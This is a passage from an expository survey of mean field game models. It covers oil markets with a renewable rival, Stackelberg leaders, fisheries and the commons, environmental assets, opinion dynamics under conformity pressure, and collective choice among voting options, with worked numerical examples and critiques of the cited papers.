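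Chan and Sircar find that as c falls from 1, the oil producers initially sell more. The following table shows the effect when they all start with reserves of 5 and the interest rate is 5%.

| Rival's cost | Years until the rival enters | Oil output today | Oil price today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | never | 0.261 | 0.48 |
| 0.9 | 24 | 0.262 | 0.48 |
| 0.75 | 5 | 0.268 | 0.46 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.242 | 0.39 |

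Each oil producer in the model sells more before the rival enters because it expects lower prices afterwards, as in the green paradox. Chan and Sircar describe the extra output as a strategy to keep the rival out, and see it as an explanation of OPEC's decision, but each producer is too small to affect whether the rival enters. The extra output is also small, at most about 2% in the table, and most of the fall in the price comes from the rival's own sales.

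The model also reverses the usual picture of the market, in which OPEC is one large seller and the shale companies are many small ones. Chan and Sircar chose their parameters for illustration and did not fit them to oil prices or output. Graewe and colleagues' examples are also illustrative, so of these models only the mining model has parameters calibrated to historical data.

### When one player matters to everybody

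A seller with 40% of the market keeps its influence no matter how many small producers there are. Its decisions change the price for everyone, and shocks to its output do not average out. The distribution m of the small producers' reserves therefore depends on what happens to the large seller, so the small producers can no longer rely on a single forecast of m.

A large seller also values its reserves differently. Ludkovski and Sircar, in *Game Theoretic Models for Energy Production*, describe a market with one oil owner and n − 1 active renewable producers, in which the owner's rent grows at the rate

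(½ + 1/(2n)) r.

With no competitors this rate is r, as in Hotelling's rule, but with one competitor it is ¾ of r. The more oil the owner has left, the less its competitors sell, so reserves bring an extra benefit and their value doesn't need to grow as fast. A producer in a continuum gets no such benefit because nobody reacts to its reserves, so without noise its rent grows at the full rate r.

Two kinds of model add a large player to a mean field game. In a major-player game, the small players respond to the large player's state and to their own distribution given the large player's history so far. All players choose their strategies simultaneously, and nobody gains by deviating alone. In a leader–follower, or Stackelberg, game, the large player first announces a plan, chosen with the small players' response in mind. The small players then play a mean field game that depends on this plan.

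By moving first, the large seller can deter competitors. Suppose that it has no costs and faces many small sellers with a cost of 0.45, and that prices follow the same formulas as in the 2014 model. If everyone chooses simultaneously in a single period, the large seller sells 0.49 and the small ones sell 0.02 on average. As a leader, the large seller would sell 0.55, just enough to keep the others out. Its price would fall from 0.49 to 0.45, but its profit would rise from 0.240 to 0.248. This works only if the leader can commit to selling 0.55, because once the others have stayed out, it would prefer to sell 0.5. Compared with the continuum model, this example is closer to the claim that OPEC was trying to drive out the frackers.

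Bensoussan, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *On Convergence Rates of General N-Player Stackelberg Games*, prove that the solution of the game with infinitely many followers is an approximate equilibrium of the game with N followers. Whatever the leader's plan, no follower can gain much by deviating, and the leader can't do much better by changing plans. Followers may learn of the leader's actions after a delay that only they know.

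If the leader's control does not affect the strength of its noise and a follower's state has at most three coordinates, the possible gain is at most of order N^(−1/6). The bound improves to N^(−1/4) if the delays can take only discrete values, such as a day or a week. It is N^(−1/2) in any dimension if the population affects the game only through averages that enter separately from the players' own states and controls. Multiplying the number of followers by 100 reduces these three bounds by factors of 2.2, 3.2 and 10. Bensoussan and colleagues cite an earlier rate of N^(−1/(d+4)) for major-player games, where d is the number of coordinates of a small player's state.

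Followers in these theorems affect one another through their states, and none of them leaves the game. The rates therefore don't apply directly to oil producers, who interact through their sales and leave when their reserves run out.

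## Fisheries and other shared renewable resources

An oil producer can leave a barrel in the ground and sell it later, but nobody owns the fish in the open sea, so a fish that one fisher leaves may be caught by another. Fish also reproduce, so a smaller stock usually means fewer fish for everyone in later years. Economists call the resulting overuse the tragedy of the commons, a phrase that Garrett Hardin made famous in 1968. *How can the tragedy of the commons be prevented?* (Dayanıklı and Laurière, 2024) gives the example of shepherds who each add sheep to a shared pasture and together risk destroying the grass.

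### Why a negligible fisher saves nothing

Suppose two players share a stock of size 1, and each maximises the logarithm of what they take plus the logarithm of what remains. In the Nash equilibrium each takes a third, although both would be better off taking a quarter, as *Steering Noncooperative Games Through Conjecture Design* (2025) notes. With N players the equilibrium leaves 1/(N + 1) of the stock, so a hundred players leave less than 1%, while the best outcome for the group always leaves half. Each player keeps everything they take, but the loss from a smaller remaining stock falls on all N players.

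In a mean field game, players ignore this loss completely because each is too small to affect the future stock, so the rent on a fish left in the sea is zero. A fisher who correctly predicts that the stock will collapse still has no reason to catch less, because one person's restraint would not prevent it.

### A fishery with partly cooperative fishers

Dayanıklı and Laurière (2025), in *Cooperation, Competition, and Common Pool Resources in Mean Field Games*, study this problem in a model with one species of fish. Let S be the stock, as a share of its size without fishing, and let X̄ be the average fishing effort. The stock follows

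dS/dt = rS(1 − S) − qSX̄.

The first term is natural growth, which is fastest when the stock is at half its maximum. The second is the total catch, where q reflects the size of the fleet. An individual fisher's state is their effort X, which follows dX = α dt + σ dB, and their profit per unit of time is

PSX − c₁X − ½c₂X² − ½c₃α², with P = p₀ − p₁qSX̄.

SX is the fisher's own catch, and its price P falls as the total catch rises. The other terms are the costs of fishing and of changing effort.

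Purely selfish fishers take both S and X̄ as given. Mean field control, the planner's solution, is the other extreme. Dayanıklı and Laurière study two kinds of behaviour in between.

In the first, every fisher is partly cooperative and plans as if the average effort were λX̄ plus 1 − λ times their own expected effort. This means they act as if a share 1 − λ of the fleet would copy whatever they do. Dayanıklı and Laurière call 1 − λ the level of altruism, although these fishers do not value other people's profits.

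In the second, a share p of the fishers is selfish and the rest cooperate fully with one another. The cooperative fishers know that the selfish ones exist and maximise the average profit of their own group.

In the numerical example, r is 0.75, the stock starts at 0.7 and the fishery runs for four units of time. Dayanıklı and Laurière use a stock of 0.3 as the level at which managers should worry, following World Wildlife Fund guidelines. The stock stays near 0.5 under full cooperation and falls below 0.3 with selfish fishers. It stays above 0.3 if every fisher is 30% altruistic (λ = 0.7), but falls below if half the fishers are fully cooperative and half are selfish.

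Profits are easier to compare once the same fishery has reached a constant stock and effort, with noise and discounting ignored. A selfish fisher increases their effort until the revenue from one more unit of effort equals its cost. A cooperative fisher also counts the loss of future fish and the fall in the price. This gives the following stocks and average profits per unit of time.

| λ or p | Stock, all fishers partly selfish (λ) | Profit | Stock, some fishers fully selfish (p) | Profit |
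|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.66 | 0.178 | 0.66 | 0.178 |
| 0.3 | 0.59 | 0.172 | 0.35 | 0.039 |
| 0.5 | 0.53 | 0.157 | 0.32 | 0.025 |
| 0.7 | 0.46 | 0.126 | 0.31 | 0.019 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.014 | 0.30 | 0.014 |

Selfish fishers lose more than 90% of the profit they could have made. They recover most of it if everyone is slightly altruistic, but much less if a large minority, or even a majority, cooperates and the rest remain selfish. When p is 0.3, the cooperative fishers cut their effort to 0.08 and the selfish ones raise theirs to 1.43. Each selfish fisher then earns 0.102, compared with 0.011 for each cooperative one. Dayanıklı and Laurière find the same free riding over a shorter period, but it does less damage there because changing effort is costly and the selfish fishers have less time to increase theirs.

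Stocks are generally lower in the four-period example than in the table. The fishers start with an average effort of 1, which would eventually wipe out the fish if it continued, and even cooperative fishers gain nothing from fish left at the end.

Both kinds of mixed equilibrium are approximate equilibria of the corresponding games with many fishers. Dayanıklı and Laurière prove that each exists and is unique if the period is short enough.

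### Why many commons survive

Dayanıklı and Laurière introduced these mixtures because the selfish equilibrium is often a poor prediction. They cite Elinor Ostrom, who found in field research that communities often protect shared resources through local rules and mutual restraint. They also cite work by Timothée Brochier and colleagues, in which fishers' own reorganisation helps explain how overexploited fisheries recover without a central planner.

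This evidence gives good reason to doubt the purely selfish model, but it doesn't show that λ or p describes these communities. In the example, which uses illustrative parameters, varying λ can produce any long-run stock between 0.30 and 0.66. The model also takes the level of cooperation as given. Ostrom's local rules work partly because people can observe and respond to one another, whereas in a mean field game nobody reacts to an individual. A fishery with twenty boats may avoid collapse because its fishers are not negligible, and λ would then summarise the effect of their rules without explaining it.

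### Fishers who choose where to fish

Kobeissi, Mazari-Fouquer and Ruiz-Balet (2024), in *Mean-field games for harvesting problems*, study a fleet of fixed size whose members choose only where to fish. A fisher's state is their position, and they earn the density of fish around them minus ½α² for moving at velocity α. Let θ(t, x) be the density of fish and m(t, x) the density of fishers. In one dimension, and if fishers catch only the fish exactly where they are, the fish follow

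∂ₜθ − μ ∂ₓₓθ = θ(k(x) − θ) − εmθ.

Here μ measures how fast the fish spread out, k(x) how good conditions are at x, and ε the fishing pressure. The HJB equation for the fishers' value and the Kolmogorov equation for m complete the system. Unlike in the standard model, a fisher's reward depends on where the fleet has been as well as where it is now, because earlier fishing affects how many fish are left.

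The steady state is easiest to see on a ring of length 1, with k = 1 everywhere and no noise in the fishers' movements. Fishers then stay only where the fish are densest. If part of the ring had no fishers, its fish would be at least as dense as those elsewhere, and fishers would move in. The fleet therefore spreads over the whole ring, and the density of fish is 1 − ε everywhere. If ε is above 1, the fish die out.

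The fish could survive much heavier fishing if the fleet stayed together. If all the fishers remain at a single point and μ is below 1/π² (about 0.1), enough fish grow up on the rest of the ring to keep the population alive, however large ε is. Every fisher then has a positive catch. But this is not an equilibrium, because each fisher would catch more by moving into the unfished water. A rule that closed the rest of the ring to fishing would save both the fish and the fishers' income.

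Kobeissi and colleagues prove that the same kind of threshold exists when k(x) is symmetric and falls steadily with distance from the best spot. Fish survive in exactly one steady state if ε is below the average of k, and in none if ε is above it.

### When the spatial equilibrium is unique

Kobeissi and colleagues prove uniqueness over a finite period when fishing is sufficiently weak. Similar results usually require the interaction to be exponentially small in the length T of the game, but here the same limit on ε works for every T. The result assumes that the fish start at their unfished steady state, and that either the space is one-dimensional or conditions are nearly the same everywhere. The proof shows that weak fishing implies a version of Lasry and Lions's monotonicity condition, summed over the whole period.

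In a long game, the fish density is close to its steady state most of the time. If the game has length T, the squared difference between the two, averaged over space and time, is at most of order 1/T. Making the game a hundred times as long therefore makes the bound on the typical difference ten times smaller. A fisher's average profit per unit of time also approaches its steady-state value as T grows.

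Newer work replaces weak fishing with a condition on the fish themselves. If fish did not move, their steady-state density would be k − εm wherever they survived. More fishers would always mean fewer fish in the same place, which is what monotonicity requires. Movement complicates this, because fishing in one place also reduces the stock elsewhere. Lamonaca, Mazari-Fouquer and Nadin (2026), in *Uniqueness and attractiveness of stationary solutions in a harvesting mean field game*, show that movement causes no problem as long as the density does not change too steeply. If one steady state satisfies

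μ(∂ₓθ)²/θ³ ≤ 4

everywhere, it is the only one, and the fish and the fleet approach it in long games. Most such conditions compare every possible pair of solutions, whereas this one needs only a single solution. In a uniform lake there is a steady state with constant θ, so the left side is zero and no further check is necessary.

Lamonaca and colleagues leave open whether the equilibrium over time is unique under their condition. They also point out that one fisher with modern equipment may have a non-negligible effect on the stock.

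### Chasing a retreating stock

In these spatial models, even a very small population can recover if fishing stops. But some species die out once they become too rare, for example because they can't find mates. Kobeissi, Mazari-Fouquer and Ruiz-Balet (2023), in *The tragedy of the commons*, model this with a growth rate such as θ(θ − η)(1 − θ), which is negative when the density θ is below η. If there is no fishing and η is below ½, a population that occupies half of a long coastline spreads into the empty half.

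In the equilibria that Kobeissi and colleagues construct, selfish fishers work near the edge of the fish population and push it back at a constant speed c. They must move at the same speed to keep up with the retreating fish. Each could go slightly faster to reach areas where fish are denser, but in equilibrium the discounted value of the extra catch equals the cost of the extra speed.

They also construct a case in which a coordinated strategy gives every fisher a higher profit while the fish continue to spread. They conjecture that such a strategy always exists when fishers are patient enough. It is also unknown whether the retreating waves are stable, so a real population that starts near one might behave differently.

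### Environmental assets in different places

Forests and green spaces stay where they are, but people may also care about those far away. Augeraud, Ghilli and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Policies for Environmental Assets under Spatial Heterogeneity and Global Awareness*, model N local authorities that each manage their own environmental asset. The asset Qᵢ regenerates at rate γ and the authority consumes it at rate αᵢ, with both local and common random shocks. The authority's utility per unit of time is

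ln(αᵢQᵢ) + a ln Qᵢ + b ln Q̃,

where Q̃ is the geometric mean of all N assets. The weights a and b measure how much people value the local and the global environment, apart from what they consume.

This game has an explicit closed-loop equilibrium. Since Qᵢ makes up 1/N of ln Q̃, the total weight on ln Qᵢ is 1 + a + b/N. Consuming slightly faster brings a benefit of 1/αᵢ now but lowers ln Qᵢ at all later dates, which costs (1 + a + b/N)/ρ at discount rate ρ. Balancing the two gives

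αᵢ = ρ/(1 + a + b/N).

A planner who maximises average utility counts the full weight b and so chooses ρ/(1 + a + b) when all places are alike. The table compares outcomes for a = 1, b = 2, a discount rate of 5% and regeneration of 2% a year, without noise. The last column gives the permanent cut in consumption that would be as bad as not cooperating.

| | Consumption rate | Growth of the asset | Equivalent loss of consumption |
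|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | 1.25% | 0.75% | 0 |
| 2 places | 1.67% | 0.33% | 4% |
| 10 places | 2.27% | −0.27% | 20% |
| Limit | 2.50% | −0.50% | 26% |

Augeraud and colleagues also report an open-loop equilibrium with the higher rate ρ/(1 + a). The rate is higher than in the closed-loop equilibrium because the open-loop calculation leaves an authority's own asset out of Q̃. With the same Q̃ in both games, the two equilibria coincide. The paper instead attributes the difference to the lack of reactions in open-loop play, but nobody reacts in the closed-loop equilibrium either, because all the rates are constant.

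As N grows, the equilibrium rate approaches ρ/(1 + a), which is the unique mean field equilibrium. Concern for the global environment then has no effect on behaviour, however large b is. For identical places without common noise, Augeraud and colleagues prove that the authorities' values converge too, by solving the master equation explicitly and comparing its solution with the N-player values. The average error is at most of order 1/N. The proof covers only the equilibrium they computed, and they don't rule out others in the finite game.

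They then calculate a Pigouvian tax, which charges each authority for the damage it does to the others. If the tax reduces an authority's utility by ταᵢ, the equilibrium matches the planner's choice when

τ = b(1 − 1/N)/ρ

for identical places. The tax is higher when people care more about the global environment or discount the future less, and it does not depend on a, because authorities already take their local environment into account. But τ is in units of utility, so a government would still have to convert it into money, and the model ignores what happens to the revenue.

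Weak incentives for restraint may not prevent depletion when many populations share a resource. In *The Tragedy of the Commons in Multi-Population Resource Games* (2026), the resource level falls toward zero as the number of populations grows if these incentives are weak, but settles at a positive level if they are stronger. Dayanıklı and Laurière leave the effect of a regulator on their fishery model to future work.

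## Opinions under pressure to conform

Oil producers and fishers usually gain by doing what the others are not doing. People who express opinions often face the opposite pressure, since disagreeing with everybody else is uncomfortable. Models of how opinions spread are older than mean field games, and in most of them people follow a fixed rule instead of weighing consequences and looking ahead.

### Three rules for changing one's mind

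The simplest rule is repeated averaging, which Morris DeGroot described in 1974. At each step, each person replaces their opinion with a weighted average of all current opinions. If x(t) lists the opinions at step t and each row of the matrix W contains one person's weights, then x(t + 1) = W x(t). If everyone can influence everyone else, at least indirectly, opinions normally converge to a consensus.

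Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen added an attachment to one's first opinion. Person i now moves to

xᵢ(t + 1) = (1 − θᵢ) Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ xⱼ(t) + θᵢ xᵢ(0),

where θᵢ is the person's stubbornness, between 0 and 1. *Intransigence or compromise* (2026) gives conditions under which the opinions converge, with each final opinion a weighted average of the initial ones.

In Rainer Hegselmann and Ulrich Krause's model, people listen only to those whose opinions are close enough to their own. Jond and Yıldız (2024) note in *A Game Approach to Multi-dimensional Opinion Dynamics in Social Networks* that this produces clusters of opinion instead of a consensus.

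Suppose three people start with opinions of 0, 0.2 and 1 and give equal weight to everyone they listen to. Under DeGroot's rule all three move to 0.4. With a stubbornness of ½ they end at 0.2, 0.3 and 0.7. If they ignore anyone more than 0.3 away, the first two meet at 0.1 and the third stays at 1.

### Choosing an opinion

The Friedkin–Johnsen rule can also describe a choice. In *Coevolutionary Dynamics of Actions and Opinions in Social Networks* (2022), a person's cost is

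½(1 − θᵢ) Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ (xᵢ − xⱼ)² + ½θᵢ (xᵢ − xᵢ(0))².

The rule gives each person exactly the opinion that minimises this cost, given what the others think now. The person can jump to any opinion at once and start afresh at the next step, so they have no reason to look ahead.

In the mean field version, changing one's mind takes effort. An opinion is a state X with dX = α dt + σ dB, where the control α is the speed at which a person shifts their opinion and the noise represents chance experiences. Each person minimises the expected total over time of

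½α² + (w/2)(X − M(t))² + (k/2)(X − X₀)².

Here M(t) is the population's mean opinion, X₀ is the person's initial view, w is the pressure to conform and k is stubbornness. Since people change their opinions gradually, they need to know where public opinion will be later as well as where it is now. Like the hikers who want to stay near the group, these players have costs that satisfy displacement monotonicity, so the game has only one equilibrium over a fixed period.

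Anticipation matters most when public opinion is moving. Suppose w = 3, k = 1, there is no noise, and everybody holds opinion 0 when a news report privately convinces them all that 1 is right. The stubbornness term now pulls them toward 1.

People who expect public opinion to stay at 0 aim for a compromise of ¼. They revise this aim as they see the others move, and the population's remaining distance from 1 shrinks at a rate of k/√(w + k) = ½. People with a correct forecast realise that everyone else has heard the same news and will move too. They don't expect to differ from the others, so they move as if there were no pressure to conform, and the distance shrinks at a rate of √k = 1. Both populations end at 1, but the first takes 1.4 units of time to get halfway there and the second takes 0.7.

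### How much disagreement survives

Now suppose that people's initial views differ and that the game lasts a long time. As in the hikers' game, the mean stays at its initial value m₀ in equilibrium. The conformity and stubbornness costs then combine into a single quadratic cost, which is lowest at

A = (w m₀ + k X₀)/(w + k).

Far from the final date, the best control is −√(w + k)(X − A). Each person's opinion therefore fluctuates around A, which keeps a share k/(k + w) of the person's initial distance from the mean. If the initial variance is V₀, the long-run variance is

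V₀/(1 + w/k)² + σ²/(2√(w + k)).

The table gives the final spread for opinions with an initial standard deviation of 0.2, with k = 1.

| w/k | Share of initial differences that remains | Final standard deviation, no noise | Final standard deviation, σ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0.200 | 0.212 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.100 | 0.116 |
| 3 | 25% | 0.050 | 0.071 |
| 9 | 10% | 0.020 | 0.045 |
| 99 | 1% | 0.002 | 0.022 |

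Without noise, the remaining disagreement depends only on the ratio w/k, so doubling both weights makes people settle faster but leaves them just as far apart. Noise adds a second kind of disagreement, which depends on the sum of the weights and falls slowly as they increase. Differences that come from initial views are permanent, so the same people stay on the same side of the mean, whereas noise creates temporary differences and people keep changing places.

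Without noise, the Friedkin–Johnsen rule leads to the same final opinions if everyone weights everyone equally and θ = k/(k + w). *Do Stubborn Users Always Cause More Polarization and Disagreement?* (2024) proves that in a rule-based model on any network, when all users are equally stubborn, making them more stubborn raises a combined measure of polarisation and disagreement.

Stubbornness also determines where the population settles. *Linear-Quadratic N-person and Mean-Field Games with Ergodic Cost* (Bardi and Priuli, 2014) studies players who minimise a long-run average cost and want only to be close to one another. If their states have no drift of their own, an equilibrium exists around every possible mean, because the starting point no longer matters and any common position is as good as another. With even a little attachment to initial views, the only possible long-run mean is m₀.

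### Consensus among finitely many players

Niazi, Özgüler and Yıldız (2016), in *Consensus as a Nash Equilibrium of a Dynamic Game*, solve a game with n players, almost the same costs and no noise. The difference is that each player pays (w/2)(xᵢ − xⱼ)² for every other player j, so the pressure to conform adds up over the group. The game has a unique open-loop equilibrium. At time t, a player's distance from the average initial opinion is the initial distance multiplied by

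k/λ + (nw/λ) cosh(√λ (T − t))/cosh(√λ T), with λ = k + nw.

In a long game this factor approaches k/(k + nw). For ten players with w = 2 and k = 0.2, only 1% of the initial differences remain, and for a hundred players 0.1%. Reducing both weights to a fifth of these values slows the players down, but they end up with almost the same opinions as before.

If each pair's weight is w/n instead of w, the factor becomes k/(k + w), and the finite game has exactly the mean field solution for every n. The total pressure on each player then no longer depends on the size of the group, and 9% of the differences always remain. A modeller therefore has to decide whether a person in a larger group feels more total pressure or the same amount, as the mean field model assumes.

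In the paper's model, the players reach full consensus only if nobody is stubborn, and only in the limit as the game becomes infinitely long. In a game that ends at a finite time T, a player whose opinion is already close to the others' has little to gain from further effort to close the gap.

Ghaderi and Srikant (2012), in *Opinion Dynamics in Social Networks*, consider a one-shot game in which people want to agree with their contacts. Without stubborn players, any opinion shared by everyone is a Nash equilibrium, because anyone who deviates alone ends up disagreeing with their contacts. The equilibrium condition therefore doesn't determine which opinion people will share. If people repeatedly respond to their contacts' latest opinions, they normally converge to an average of the initial opinions, weighted by each person's number of contacts. On a ring with an even number of people, they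 may never converge. Each person averages their two neighbours' opinions and ignores their own, so two alternating groups can swap opinions forever. This doesn't happen if people also give a little weight to their own previous opinion.

### One stubborn advertiser

In Stella, Bagagiolo and colleagues (2013), in *Opinion dynamics and stubbornness through mean-field games*, ordinary people have no attachment to their initial views. The only stubborn player is an advertiser, who wants everyone to hold opinion 0. A person's opinion follows

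dX = (α + b) dt + σ dB,

where b is the advertiser's push, which can differ from person to person, as in targeted advertising. People minimise ½[a₁(M − X)² + c₁α²] per unit of time and the advertiser minimises ½[a₂X² + c₂b²], with similar quadratic costs at the end. The strategies are

α = −(q₁/c₁)(X − M) and b = −(q₂/c₂)X,

where q₁ and q₂ solve two ordinary differential equations. People move toward the mean while the advertiser pulls them toward 0. In a large population the mean therefore shrinks at the rate q₂/c₂, and public opinion ends up at the advertiser's position however strong the pressure to conform is.

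Individual noise keeps people from agreeing completely. If q₁ and q₂ are constant, the standard deviation around the mean settles at

σ/√(2(q₁/c₁ + q₂/c₂)).

Stella and colleagues call the outcome an ε-consensus, meaning that opinions gather near the advertiser's. For n people, their theorem bounds the mean opinion's distance from 0 by an amount that shrinks like 1/n, and the bound eventually holds with certainty. This is too strong, because the average of n independent noise terms has strength σ/√n. The mean's typical distance from 0 is therefore σ√(c₂/(2q₂n)), and it occasionally exceeds any fixed limit. With n = 1,000, σ = 0.05 and q₂/c₂ = 1.5, the typical distance is 0.0009, compared with a claimed bound of 0.00003.

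The advertiser's strategy also does not account for conformity, which pulls each person back up toward the mean while the mean is above 0. An advertiser who took this into account would push harder. With q₁/c₁ = 1 and q₂/c₂ = 1.5, public opinion would still approach 0, but at a rate of about 1.85 instead of 1.5.

The simulations start with 1,000 people whose opinions average 0.8, with a standard deviation of 0.05. Raising q₁ makes their opinions converge faster, and raising q₂ brings them to 0 faster. When σ is 0.05, the simulated spread first rises and then fluctuates without disappearing. Stella and colleagues conclude that only stronger attraction could reduce it. Under the formula above, stronger attraction would help, but the spread should fall to 0.022 even without it, so the simulation does not seem to follow the model's equations closely.

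### Preparing for the worst

Bauso, Tembine and Başar (2016), in *Opinion Dynamics in Social Networks through Mean-Field Games*, replace the advertiser with an adversary who wants to do as much harm as possible. Each player is now a whole social group, and its state can be a list of opinions on several topics. With one topic, the group's opinion follows dX = (α + d) dt + σ dB, where d is the disturbance. The group chooses α to minimise, and the adversary chooses d to maximise, the expected total of

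½[a(M − X)² + cα² − γ²d²].

The last term makes large disturbances costly for the adversary, so a higher γ means a weaker adversary. The HJB equation now contains a maximum as well as a minimum. If v is its solution, the strategies are

α = −∂ₓv/c and d = ∂ₓv/γ².

Each group moves toward the mean, while the disturbance pushes it away. In equilibrium, no group can gain by deviating, even under the worst disturbance. In a long game, the net pull toward the mean is √(a(1/c − 1/γ²)) per unit of distance, so the groups gather only if γ² is greater than c.

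Let a = c = 1. Without an adversary, the pull is 1. If γ² = 2, each group's effort per unit of distance rises to 1.41, but the disturbance cancels half of it, leaving a net pull of 0.71. The long-run standard deviation is then 19% higher than without an adversary. If the groups prepare for this disturbance and it never comes, all their effort goes into conforming, and the standard deviation is 16% lower than if they had not prepared.

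This disturbance can be very large briefly, provided its total energy is limited. Bauso, Tembine and Başar also consider disturbances with a fixed limit at every moment. In that case the groups' speed is also limited but their effort is not penalized, so they always use one of their most extreme moves. The paper's condition for keeping opinions under control is that the groups can more than offset every possible disturbance. With a single opinion, a top speed of U and a disturbance of at most D, each group moves toward the mean at a net speed of U − D, and the long-run standard deviation is σ²/(√2(U − D)).

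In both versions, the text describes opinions as converging to the mean, but the theorems prove only that the differences stay within some bound with high probability. Permanent noise rules out a stronger result. In simulations with 1,000 groups and no initial bias, the spread falls close to zero about halfway through the run.

### Do people forecast public opinion?

All these equilibria assume that people know how public opinion will develop and plan their own views accordingly. In *Opinion Dynamics and Stubbornness via Multi-Population Mean-Field Games*, Bauso, Pesenti and Tolotti accept earlier criticism that solving a mean field game does not correspond to "any reasonable dynamic process that agents are likely to follow in practice". Jond and Yıldız's finite game also requires players to know one another's cost functions, although they propose a version in which each player uses only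 information from their neighbours.

The older rules have better evidence. According to *Countering Election Sway* (2025), Friedkin and Francesco Bullo stressed that the Friedkin–Johnsen model is the only one tested in a consistent series of experiments with people. But that model and the mean field model can lead to the same final opinions, so data on final opinions cannot show whether people looked ahead.

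One reply is to drop the forecast and assume, as Bauso, Pesenti and Tolotti do, that people are myopic and expect the current distribution of opinions to last forever. The first population in the news example behaved this way, and it moved at half the speed but reached the same opinion. Once opinions have settled, myopic expectations are correct, so the long-run outcome is still an equilibrium of the game.

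In one mean field game model of opinion dynamics, the benefit of holding an opinion depends on the logarithm of its popularity, and stubborn people prefer to stay near their group's initial average opinion. The pressure to conform is therefore weaker when opinions are more spread out, which can let them spread further. With one group, no stubbornness, and both the noise and the effort cost set to 1, the variance of opinions settles at 1 if the discount rate is 0.5. If people are more impatient, with a discount rate of 1.2, the variance grows without limit. Giving stubbornness a weight of 10% at this higher rate is enough to stabilise the variance at 2.5.

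In *Forward-Forward Mean Field Games in mathematical modeling with application to opinion formation*, Festa, Göttlich and Ricciardi (2023) instead assume that people base their expectations on the past. At time t, people expect the population to retrace its history in reverse, starting with the most recent events. Both equations then run forward in time, so nobody needs to know the future. People who discount heavily react only to the present. Festa and colleagues prove that their equations have a unique solution, but concede that the model is not strictly a game, since the population does not follow the path people plan for.

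In the news example, such people would see public opinion rise from 0 and expect it to fall back. Without discounting, its distance from 1 would eventually shrink at a rate of √(w + k) − √w = 0.27, compared with ½ for myopic people and 1 for people with a correct forecast.

Other modellers defend the use of equilibrium. Niazi and colleagues cite the interpretation that people are likely to reach a Nash equilibrium if they play the same game several times, which may suit recurring elections better than a new controversy. Bauso, Tembine and Başar suggest that their disturbance can represent irrational behaviour, but a disturbance that always does the most damage is itself the result of careful optimisation. They also argue that their players respond to their own costs and are not "programmed" to behave in a certain way. This is an advantage when circumstances change. For example, if only the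 costs before a vote matter, players put less effort into conforming as the vote approaches, while a fixed averaging rule stays the same.

Data on how opinions move could help decide between these assumptions. Lasting differences between people give the ratio w/k, and the speed at which one person recovers from a private shock gives √(w + k). Together they determine both weights. Each kind of forecast then implies a different speed at which the whole population responds to shared news.

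## Polarisation, voting, networks and data on opinions

In the conformity models, opinions gather around a single mean. An election ends differently because voters can hold any mixture of views during the campaign but must choose one of a few candidates when they vote. If they also like to agree with one another, several different splits of the population may be possible.

### Choosing between fixed options

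Salhab, Malhamé and Le Ny (2015), in *A Dynamic Game Model of Collective Choice in Multi-Agent Systems*, study people who start at different points in a space of opinions and must reach one of several fixed options by time T. Each person is penalised for the effort of moving, for being far from the population's mean and, heavily, for ending far from every option. There is no noise, so each person can pick an option at the start and head for it.

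Finding an equilibrium normally requires a forecast of the population's whole path, but here the starting mean and the share of people choosing each option are enough to calculate the path of the mean. The pulls toward the mean cancel when everyone's movements are averaged, so the mean moves like a single person who ignores the crowd and heads for the average of the chosen options. This path determines which option each person prefers, which gives a new set of shares. In equilibrium, the new shares equal the ones used to calculate the path.

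Suppose that opinions are numbers, the options are −1 and 1, and everyone must reach one of them after one unit of time. The running cost is ½α² + (w/2)(X − M)², where M is the mean and w is the pressure to conform. If M starts at 0 and people expect a share s to choose option 1, then M moves in a straight line from 0 to 2s − 1. Comparing the costs of the two destinations shows that a person who starts at x chooses option 1 if

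x > −c(2s − 1), with c = cosh√w − (sinh√w)/√w.

Without pressure to conform, c is zero and everyone chooses the nearer option. With w = 1, c is 0.37, and if people expect 95% to choose option 1, even someone who starts at −0.3 chooses it.

Suppose the starting positions are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation σ₀. An even split is then always an equilibrium. Near it, raising the expected share by one percentage point raises the actual share by 0.8c/σ₀ points. If this increase is more than one point, there are two other equilibria, one for each possible majority; if it is less, the even split is the only equilibrium. With w = 1, the threshold is σ₀ = 0.29. The table also shows results for nonzero starting means.

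| Starting mean | Starting standard deviation | Possible shares choosing option 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0 | 0.2 | 5%, 50% or 95% |
| 0.02 | 0.2 | 7%, 40% or 97% |
| 0.045 | 0.2 | 19% or 98% |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 99% |

There are exactly two equilibria only in the borderline case, where the two lower ones merge just before they disappear. Salhab and colleagues prove the general version for normally distributed starting positions. The equilibrium is unique if the starting positions are spread out enough or their mean is far enough to one side. In one simulation, 500 people choose between options at −20 and 20 on the horizontal axis of a plane. Everyone goes right when the starting mean is at 18 on that axis, but when it is at 0.5, the share going left can be 89%, 40% or zero.

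Each of these outcomes is an approximate equilibrium for a large finite population. Salhab and colleagues suggest that people might settle on the one with the lowest total cost, but the selection results for other games show that finite populations don't always do so. The middle share is also unstable under repeated best responses.

With three options, stronger pressure to conform can turn a split into a consensus. In another simulation, 75% of people choose the most popular option without such pressure, 84% with moderate pressure, and 100% with strong pressure. Penalising movement more heavily has the opposite effect, since people then prefer a nearby option to a popular one.

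### Waiting before deciding

Voters in this model never change their minds once the campaign has started. *Collective Stochastic Discrete Choice Problems* (Salhab, Malhamé and Le Ny, 2016) adds noise, which can represent unexpected events in a campaign. Choosing an option early is then risky, because later events may push a voter toward another one.

The effect is easiest to see if people ignore the crowd. When the penalty for missing both options is very large, a person at x with time τ left should head for the point

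tanh(x/(σ²τ)).

With σ = 1 and one unit of time left, someone with an opinion of 0.1 aims for 0.10 and therefore stays there. With 0.1 units left, someone with the same opinion aims for 0.76. So people stay near the middle while much can still change, and commit as the deadline approaches.

In an infinite population, the share of people who choose each option is predictable, even though a particular person's choice is not. In a finite population, errors in the forecast build up over time. Salhab and colleagues suggest that people could correct them by communicating occasionally.

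### Switching between two states

In *Socio-economic applications of finite state mean field games*, Gomes, Velho and Wolfram (2014) give people only two possible states. As in the game about ending with the majority, the penalty for switching is half the square of the switching rate. But people now also incur a penalty throughout the game that depends on how many others are in each state.

In the simplest example, this cost is the share of players in the other state. In simulations with 100 players, the advantage of one state over the other again jumps when the players are evenly split.

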